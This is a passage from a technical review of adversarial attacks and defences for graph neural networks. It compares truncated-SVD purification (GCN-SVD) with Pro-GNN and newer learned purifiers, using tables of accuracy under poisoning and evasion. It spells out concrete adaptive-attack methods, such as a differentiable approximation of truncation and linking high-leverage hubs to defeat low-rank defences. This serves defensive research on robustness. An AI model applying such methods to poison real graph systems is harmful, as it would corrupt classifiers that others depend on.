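| Truncated SVD | 78.5 | 26.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 76.3 | 69.9 |
| GARNET | 81.3 | 77.7 |

LowBlow did no more damage to the undefended network than Metattack did, so the drop to 26.0% is due to the truncation. Deng and colleagues think GARNET held up because it links each node to many near neighbours, and that set changes little when the nodes' positions shift slightly. They used LowBlow rather than an attack designed for GARNET because GARNET's nearest-neighbour step has no usable gradient. The 77.7% may therefore overstate how well GARNET would withstand an attacker who knew how it worked.

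### Seven defences, each with its own attack

LowBlow left open whether an attacker could defeat truncation by flipping a small number of whole edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues answered this in a wider study of seven popular defences of different kinds, which they chose before running any experiments. Four of these, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, clean the graph. Of the others, GRAND trains on randomly blanked features, RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

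They used Citeseer and a graph they call Cora ML, which has the same number of nodes (2,485) and edges (5,069) as Cora's largest component. They tested every defence against global and local attacks, both as poisoning and as evasion, on five random splits of each graph. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 edges, and could change up to twice as many edges as the target had.

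For each attack budget, the researchers ran several attacks and kept the most damaging result. For global evasion, they mainly used projected gradient descent (PGD), which assigns a probability to each possible edge flip, adjusts the probabilities by gradient and then samples whole edges. For global poisoning, they used Metattack and a new attack, Meta-PGD, which runs PGD through the entire training process. For single targets, they used a brute-force search that tried every flip at the target or its neighbours and made the most damaging one. For comparison, they also tested the defences against attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. They tuned each defence and the undefended GCN to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

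GCN-SVD did worst. On Cora ML, its accuracy fell to 24% when a global poisoning attack changed 2.5% of the edges, and to 9% when a global evasion attack changed 5%. Guessing at random among the seven topics would score about 14%.

The summary score for global attacks measures how much more accurate a model is than a graph-free network as the attack budget grows. A score of 0 means the model is no better than that network, and 1 means perfect accuracy. GCN-SVD scored less than 0.02 under global evasion attacks. A defender facing this attacker would do better to discard the graph almost as soon as the attacker starts changing edges.

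The other defences also lost much of their reported advantage. The average summary score across all seven defences was 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the rest did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings.

Pro-GNN was much harder to attack, but it is not one of the two exceptions. A perturbation found by PGD worked as poisoning only if the defender trained Pro-GNN from the same random starting weights as the attack had used. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies from different starting weights and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each step. Meta-PGD tended to stall, so they started it from a strong attack on a GCN.

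Leaving the nuclear norm out of the copies of Pro-GNN used to prepare the attack did not weaken the attack on the full defence. This suggests that the nuclear norm gave Pro-GNN little protection of its own. The graphs poisoned to attack Pro-GNN also did considerable damage to other defences.

### Why edges at hubs survive

The obvious way to attack GCN-SVD is to follow the gradient of the classification error back through the SVD. This works badly because singular vectors react so strongly to small changes that the gradient is unstable. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that the defence was robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead replaced truncation with an approximation that is easy to differentiate:

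$$(A+\delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $P_{ii}$ is the leverage of node $i$. Each false edge then counts only for the share of its weight that should survive. The approximation assumes that the leading singular vectors stay roughly the same during the attack, which they found to be true in practice.

The same weights improve other attacks. Brute-force search can skip every edge with $W_{ij}$ below 0.2, and Nettack can add $\log W_{ij}$ to an edge's score. A first working attack on GCN-SVD took about three days to develop. Even a crude method that computes one gradient and flips all the edges at once worked well against GCN-SVD, though it was weak against every other defence.

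The successful attacks joined nodes with very high degrees, which tend to have high leverage. For example, consider a graph of two separate stars, each with a hub and ten outer nodes. It has rank 4, so truncation to rank 4 leaves it unchanged. If the attacker links two outer nodes from different stars, truncation reduces the false edge's weight to 0.22. If the attacker links the two hubs instead, the graph still has rank 4, so the false edge keeps its full weight.

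Truncation weakens the true edges, so a false edge that keeps its full weight counts at least seven times as much as an average true one at rank 16 on Cora. Truncation also spreads false edges over the neighbours of the nodes they join. These effects may explain how about 250 edges can make the model misclassify nine nodes in ten, and why the truncated graph is easier to attack than the original. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest only that the attacks exploit a sensitivity to changes at high-degree nodes.

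Ordinary attacks tend to link their targets to nodes with few edges. *GUARD* recorded which nodes three gradient-based attacks chose for these links. Fifty nodes accounted for almost 90% of the choices on Cora and about 80% on Pubmed, and most of the chosen nodes had no more than two edges. This happens because the GCN's normalisation gives a neighbour less weight the more edges it has. The global attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise connected nodes of below-average degree against most defences, but connected hubs against GCN-SVD.

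A rough calculation shows that truncation can make hubs more useful to the attacker than low-degree nodes. For a target with four edges, a GCN gives a weight of 0.24 to a false neighbour that had one edge before the attack, but only 0.04 to a hub that had a hundred, so without a defence the low-degree node is about six times as useful. In a graph the size of Cora's largest component, truncation to rank 50 leaves a false edge between two nodes of average leverage with at most about 4% of its weight, while an edge to a hub with leverage close to 1 keeps nearly all of it. If we ignore the effect of truncation on the degrees, the hub is then about four times as useful as the low-degree node.

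### How much the attacker has to know

The preference for low-degree nodes also explains why GCN-SVD can do well against attackers who don't know about it. *GUARD* tested five such attacks on 1,000 target nodes in Cora, with as many changes as the target had edges. The attacks came after training. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | GCN | GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| FGA | 11.9 | 74.2 |
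| IG-FGSM | 15.2 | 77.5 |
| RBCD | 10.7 | 70.1 |
| Nettack | 7.9 | 65.2 |

GCN-SVD scored 77.8% on the clean graph, so IG-FGSM did almost no damage to it. Under IG-FGSM and Nettack it beat the defence that *GUARD* proposes when both used a GCN. All five scores are above the 62.1% that a graph-free network reached on Cora in the Pro-GNN experiments, though the margin under Nettack is only three points. So truncation seems to preserve some useful information here, rather than protecting nodes only by emptying their rows.

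Mujkanovic and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence. They accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know all this, and that transferred attacks are therefore relevant to security too. They also published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. GCN-SVD would partly pass this test without the graphs made for it, so attacks designed for other defences do not break it completely.

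But an attacker may not need full knowledge. The weights $W_{ij}$ depend only on the graph and the rank, and in the usual gray-box setting the attacker already has the graph. They could train a surrogate, guess a rank of 10 or 50 and favour edges at hubs. It is not known how well this would work, because the study compares attackers who know everything about the defence with attackers who know nothing about it. Relying on secrecy about the use of truncation would be risky, since GCN-SVD is a standard method.

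### Which components do effective attacks change?

Mujkanovic and colleagues also compared the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after global attacks that changed 7.5% of the edges. Attacks on GCN-SVD strongly changed the leading values, but changed the trailing ones less than attacks on an undefended GCN did. One would expect this from attacks designed to survive truncation.

More surprisingly, effective attacks on the undefended GCN could also lie in the leading part of the spectrum, contrary to the pattern that Entezari and colleagues and the Pro-GNN paper had reported in 2020. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt whether suppressing the trailing components is a good strategy at all.

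The plots alone only weakly support that conclusion because they lack a control with randomly inserted edges. The attacks mostly inserted edges, and inserting edges, even at random, never lowers the largest singular value of an adjacency matrix. The accuracy results for GCN-SVD are stronger evidence because they don't depend on interpreting a spectrum.

Some attacks target the spectrum directly. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, search for the edge flips that maximise

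$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\lambda_i-\lambda_i')^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ are the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian before and after the attack. The search requires no access to the model. A faster version tracks only the 128 smallest and 64 largest eigenvalues. These are largely the components that truncated SVD of the normalised adjacency matrix would keep.

This attack raised an undefended GCN's error on Cora from 18.4% to 22.0% by changing 5% of the edges after training. Random flips raised it to 18.9%, and GF-Attack, an earlier method based on a low-rank approximation of the spectrum, raised it to 19.8%. Disturbing the spectrum is therefore more harmful than flipping edges at random, but fairly weak by itself.

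Lin and colleagues also added the spectral distance to the objective of a version of Metattack. The GCN's error on Cora rose from 42.7% to 48.9%. On Citeseer it rose by only 0.9 points, and on Polblogs it fell slightly. They tested only undefended GCNs, so it is unclear how much damage these attacks would do to a truncated graph.

### Would the defender notice?

Entezari and colleagues defended truncation by arguing that a low-rank attack is noticeable. They compared the graph's degree distribution before and after LowBlow. Most nodes kept the same degree, but the degrees of the largest hubs changed, as one would expect if LowBlow doubles components concentrated on hubs. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that both sets of degrees followed the same power law.

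They then restricted the attack to changes that preserve the degree distribution, and found that the clean and attacked graphs again differed mainly in their small singular values. They concluded from the plotted singular values that unnoticeable attacks are "high-rank" and that truncation can stop them, but did not report GCN-SVD's accuracy under the restricted attack.

Their test is also strict. They set its threshold at 0.95, following the Nettack paper, and explain that the test then rejects 95% of pairs of samples from the same distribution. Failing it is therefore poor evidence that an observer would notice anything unusual.

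Mujkanovic and colleagues limit the attacker only by the number of edge flips. They reject the degree test, which they see as a weak extra defence. They argue that the degree distribution is just one arbitrary property of a graph, and that its connection to the classes of individual nodes is unclear. They also cite Zügner and Günnemann's finding that preserving the degree distribution barely weakens Metattack.

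The Metattack result does not show whether limiting changes to node degrees would protect GCN-SVD. Metattack can work through low-degree nodes, whereas a successful attack on GCN-SVD seems to need hubs, whose degrees are easier to monitor. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not repeat their attack on GCN-SVD with such a limit.

However, an attack can preserve degrees without being "high-rank", as the two stars show. Suppose the attacker deletes one edge from each hub to an outer node, then links the two hubs to each other and the two detached nodes to each other. Every node has the same degree as before, so no test based on degrees can detect the change. The largest piece of the new graph has singular values of 3.54 (twice) and 2.54 (twice), and the detached pair has two singular values of 1. Truncating to rank 4 therefore removes the false edge between the detached nodes but keeps the one between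 the hubs at full weight.

A defender could look for changes in the leading singular values instead of the degrees. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to do this without knowing the clean graph or what its spectrum should look like. This objection is strong for poisoning, where the defender has only the attacked graph, but weaker for evasion, where the defender trained on the clean graph and may have kept a copy. Even with a copy, the defender would have to distinguish an attack from the ordinary changes in a real network between training and use.

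### What can a defender guarantee?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, since someone may find a stronger attack later. A certificate gives a lower bound by guaranteeing that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, computed certificates for several defences, including GCN-SVD at rank 50.

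*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) adapts randomised smoothing to sparse data such as graphs. The method makes many copies of the graph with random edge flips, runs the trained classifier on each copy and combines the predictions. If the predictions agree enough, it can calculate how many edge insertions and deletions the combined prediction can withstand without changing. The guarantee is statistical because it relies on a sample of random copies.

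The overall score in this table is the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified, summed over every combination of insertions and deletions except the one with no changes. The other columns give the average number of changes that a correctly classified node is certified to withstand.

| Graph and model | Overall score | Insertions withstood | Deletions withstood | Clean accuracy |
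|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 1.84 | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| Cora-ML, GCN-SVD | 0.84 | 0.11 | 3.14 | 77.2% |
| Cora-ML, Soft Medoid GDC | 4.31 | 0.66 | 5.70 | 82.3% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 1.24 | 0.16 | 5.48 | 71.0% |
| Citeseer, GCN-SVD | 0.52 | 0.00 | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| Citeseer, Soft Medoid GDC | 2.67 | 0.45 | 5.77 | 71.1% |

GCN-SVD's overall score is less than half that of an undefended GCN on both graphs, and on Citeseer it has essentially no guarantee against even one inserted edge. Soft Medoid GDC, which Geisler and colleagues propose, does much better with almost the same clean accuracy as the GCN. It first spreads each node's links over a wider neighbourhood, then gives less weight to neighbours that are unlike the rest.

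A low certificate does not prove that a successful attack exists, and it applies to the combined classifier, not to GCN-SVD alone. However, the certificate depends on how steady the predictions are under random flips, so the low scores suggest that truncation makes the predictions less steady. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that truncation simply filters out scattered false edges, although the random flips also delete true edges.

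### Tests since the 2022 attacks

Before Mujkanovic and colleagues' study, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), which introduced the PRBCD attack, warned that most defences, including its own, can create a false sense of robustness. It advised users to check their own applications with attacks and certificates.

Two purification papers from 2026 include adaptive attacks. The threat model in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) covers both an ordinary gray-box poisoning attack and a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows every detail of the defence and looks for changes that get past the purifier. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) runs the PRBCD attack directly against its own purifier, with budgets of up to 50% of the edges.

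*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* compares purifiers but tests GCN-SVD and GCN-Jaccard only against attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. The paper's reason is that these older methods have non-differentiable cleaning steps, so each would need its own attack. This is a weak reason for GCN-SVD, since Mujkanovic and colleagues had already published a differentiable substitute for truncation. The comparison of low-rank penalties inside RGDM, also from 2026, used Metattack. Such scores may make truncated SVD look much safer than it would be against an attacker who targets hubs.

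## Do purifiers that learn what a clean graph looks like do better?

Truncated SVD treats every graph the same way, keeping whatever fits the largest patterns. Some newer purifiers learn from examples how true and false links differ, and others compare the features of the two linked nodes. In direct comparisons, these newer purifiers usually beat GCN-SVD, sometimes by 20 points or more, although Pro-GNN outscores one of them. Most of the newer purifiers need a clean graph to learn from, informative node features, or both.

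### What replaces the low-rank rule

GPR-GAE, the purifier in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (ICML 2025, posted online in May 2026), learns from damaged copies of a clean graph. Each round of training adds 1.5 random edges for every true one, hides a fifth of all the edges and gives the rest random weights. The purifier then scores the true and added edges between 0 and 1, and training raises the scores of the true edges and lowers those of the added ones. The purifier needs no class labels, and the classifier is trained separately.

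GPR-GAE describes each node with eight filters, the widest of which reaches seven edges away. Each filter learns a weight for each distance, and the weights can be negative. A GCN always averages, which makes the two ends of a false edge look more alike, whereas a negative weight can preserve the difference between them.

After training, GPR-GAE replaces each edge's weight with its score and repeats this on the reweighted graph, up to five times. This process provably converges to a stable graph if each pass shrinks the difference between any two damaged graphs. In tests on pairs of graphs with random extra edges, one pass shrank the difference to at most 46% of its original size. But the stable graph may not be the clean one, and the tests did not include adversarial edges.

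*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (August 2026) proposes ProGAP, which trains an edge detector on one clean source graph and reuses it on other graphs. ProGAP attacks the source graph with PGD and trains the detector to tell inserted edges from original ones. The detector scores each edge by combining the output of a GCN with the similarity of the two nodes' features. On the target graph, ProGAP keeps the detector fixed and trains the classifier and two vectors, called prompts. It adds the prompts to the features of nodes it considers vulnerable, which are those whose neighbours mostly have few edges or mostly differ from their own neighbours. It then deletes the edges with low scores. The method requires a clean source graph, though the target graph may already be poisoned.

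A much simpler criterion is whether connected nodes have similar text. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) use a language model to turn each node's text into a vector, then delete every edge whose two ends have a cosine similarity below a threshold. The filter needs no clean graph and no training of its own.

RGDM, a diffusion model from Wang and colleagues dated November 2026, needs no clean graph. It still relies on low rank, but in its learned features. It adds synthetic nodes, which dilutes the false edges but does not remove them. On Citeseer, 785 new edges lower the ratio of changed edges to all edges from 25% to 20.6%.

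The evidence for RGDM's version of the assumption is weaker than it looks. On the three citation graphs, the top fifth of the feature directions contains 78% to 84% of the class information, while the attack's disturbance looks more spread out. However, Wang and colleagues squared the projections for the classes but not for the attack. Squaring makes any signal that is stronger in the leading directions look more concentrated, so part of the gap comes from the choice of measure.

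### Direct comparisons

*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* compares GPR-GAE with GCN-SVD under PRBCD attacks computed on an undefended GCN. The attacks came after training, and the budgets are shares of half the total degree of the attacked nodes. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Purifier | Citeseer: clean | 25% | 50% | Pubmed: clean | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
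| None (GCN) | 71.5 | 40.0 | 25.3 | 75.1 | 37.1 | 24.1 |
| GCN-SVD | 66.7 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| GPR-GAE | 71.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 72.0 |

GPR-GAE beats GCN-SVD in every comparison and loses almost no accuracy on the clean graphs. But GCN-SVD recovers much of the accuracy lost to attacks, and it beats GCN-Jaccard, which filters edges by feature similarity, in all four attacked settings. GCN-SVD ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv, which multiplying by the thin matrices would avoid.

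The ProGAP experiments used poisoning instead. These are the accuracies when Metattack changed 25% or 50% of the edges:

| Purifier | Cora: 25% | 50% | Citeseer: 25% | 50% | Cora-ML: 25% | 50% | Pubmed: 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SVD | 63.9 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 74.7 | 46.4 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| GPR-GAE | 65.4 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 84.0 | 81.3 |
| ProGAP | 74.7 | 73.3 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

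(The ProGAP scores are for the version pretrained on Photo, a network of products. A second version learned from the clean Pubmed graph, which gives it an unfair advantage on Pubmed. In a third, two scores match those for other datasets down to the standard deviation, which suggests copying errors.)

GCN-SVD does badly at 50% on three of the graphs. But on Pubmed all three purifiers score within a point of one another, and on Cora-ML at 25% GCN-SVD beats GPR-GAE.

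GPR-GAE's scores hardly change as the attack grows, as one would expect if it used little of the graph. On the clean Citeseer graph it scored 65.2%, eight points below an undefended GCN, whereas its own paper reports a loss of 0.3 points. Poisoning violates its assumption of a clean training graph, but that cannot explain a loss on a clean graph. A graph-free baseline would help test whether GPR-GAE uses little of the graph. ProGAP trains a graph-free network to supply extra labels, but the comparison does not include that network's accuracy.

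RGDM is the only one of the four that its designers compared with Pro-GNN. With 25% of the edges changed by Metattack, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | RGDM with a GCN | RGDM with Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.1 | 69.7 | 61.4 | 72.3 |
| Citeseer | 57.2 | 69.0 | 62.8 | 70.2 |
| Polblogs | 48.7 | 63.2 | 56.5 | 66.9 |
| Pubmed | 82.7 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 87.6 |

Pro-GNN alone beats RGDM with a GCN on all four graphs, by five to eight points. Adding RGDM to Pro-GNN adds another 0.8 to 3.7 points. The scores for GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN match those in the original Pro-GNN experiments, so Wang and colleagues probably reused them. Later studies could not reproduce Pro-GNN's results.

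Under Nettack with five changes per target, GCN-SVD classified 69.2% of the Citeseer targets correctly, while RGDM with a GCN classified 55.7% correctly. On the other three graphs, the two methods were within two points of each other. Wang and colleagues also report results for a PGD attack, but these need checking because, on three datasets, the GCN's accuracy with 5% of the edges changed is exactly 8.00 points below its clean accuracy, with the same standard deviation.

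Ma and colleagues' filter worked best on Pubmed, where Metattack changed 20% of the edges. With text vectors from TAPE, a method that also uses explanations written by GPT-3.5, the filter raised a GCN's accuracy from 84.9% to 94.2%. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.9% on a citation graph of papers from 2023 onwards, which the language models are unlikely to have seen in training, and made no difference on Cora. Ma and colleagues did not test GCN-SVD or Pro-GNN.

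Accuracy on Pubmed after filtering was 94.2% under all three global attacks in the study, while accuracy without filtering ranged from 84.9% to 92.8%. The text vectors may separate the three classes so well that the edges left after filtering add little. A classifier trained on the same vectors without a graph would show whether this is true.

### Tests with an informed attacker

GPR-GAE has the most convincing adaptive test, because its designers compared eight objectives for the PRBCD attack and picked the most damaging. On Cora, the accuracy of a GCN defended by GPR-GAE fell from 79.4% to 69.7% at a budget of 25% and to 61.3% at 50%. The undefended GCN fell to 46.9% and 29.3% at the same budgets.

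This attack must store a description of every candidate edge, which takes so much memory that it could not run on ogbn-arxiv. The paper suggests that this might count as an advantage for the defender, but the protection would last only until someone found an approximation that needs less memory. Truncated SVD's unstable gradient gave it similar protection until someone approximated the gradient.

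ProGAP also did well in its adaptive test. On Cora, when the graph was attacked after training, ProGAP scored 71.5%, compared with 59.0% for an undefended GCN and 56.8% for GCN-SVD. But the attack was probably weak, since it left GCN-SVD within four points of the undefended GCN on every dataset, whereas the attack by Mujkanovic and colleagues did far more damage to GCN-SVD. The paper does not state the attack budget or explain how the attack handles ProGAP's abrupt deletion of edges, which has no useful gradient.

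Wang and colleagues gave Metattack full knowledge of RGDM, let it change the synthetic nodes' edges as well, and used SG-GSR, the strongest classifier in their study. RGDM still added 1.7 to 3.2 points when the attack also followed the gradient through its edge selection. They caution that this does not prove that RGDM is immune to other adaptive attacks. The text filter has been tested only against attackers who did not know about it.

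### The assumptions behind the learned criteria

GPR-GAE learns to tell true edges from random pairs of nodes, so an informed attacker should choose pairs that could plausibly be linked. ProGAP is trained on adversarial edges, but it relies heavily on feature similarity between nodes. Without its similarity score, the version pretrained on Pubmed fell from 77.4% to 65.7% on Cora when Metattack changed 25% of the edges. Its prompts are also based on the assumption that attackers prefer nodes with few edges, but the successful attacks on GCN-SVD did not.

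Learned purifiers do not strictly require homophily. On Chameleon, a heterophilic graph, GPR-GAE withstood an adaptive attack better than adversarial training did. ProGAP beat the defences it was compared with on Chameleon and Squirrel, even after learning from a homophilic graph. The text filter relies more on homophily, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold depends on how homophilic the graph is.

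Criteria based on content may still be harder to exploit than low rank. In the first example of this report, a link to a paper scoring −1 lowered the value of paper $v$ from 0.5 to 0.17. If a filter forced the attacker to choose a more similar paper, with a score of 0, the value would fall only to 0.42. Edges that pass such a filter tend to do less harm. Truncated SVD lacks this safeguard, because a link to a hub can survive however different the hub's features are.

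The safeguard fails if the attacker can also change the content. When Ma and colleagues combined Metattack with paraphrased text on Pubmed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.1% for one language model. They did not test the filter against this combination, but an attacker could rewrite a paper to resemble the ones it falsely cites.

### What low-rank methods still offer

Truncating the adjacency matrix needs neither a clean graph nor node features. Not needing a clean graph matters mainly for poisoning, since a defender facing evasion has normally trained on one. Because truncation ignores node features, it can be used on networks such as Polblogs, which have no text for a filter to compare, and an attacker who edits only the text cannot influence which links it keeps.

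GCN-SVD has only one setting to tune, its rank, while Pro-GNN has many. Having less to tune may give GCN-SVD little practical advantage over GPR-GAE, which used the same settings on every dataset except ogbn-arxiv, where its designers changed the share of hidden edges. GCN-SVD is also not always the fastest. In the ProGAP experiments, it took 4 seconds on Cora, about as long as ProGAP and much less than GPR-GAE's 29. On Pubmed it took 170 seconds, compared with 10 for ProGAP and 53 for GPR-GAE. ProGAP's times appear to exclude pretraining.

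Low-rank methods can also restore missing edges, as truncation did in the toy graph. ProGAP and the text filter can only delete edges, and GPR-GAE appears to reweight only the edges it receives. Being able to restore edges is a modest advantage against attacks like Metattack, which mostly insert them.
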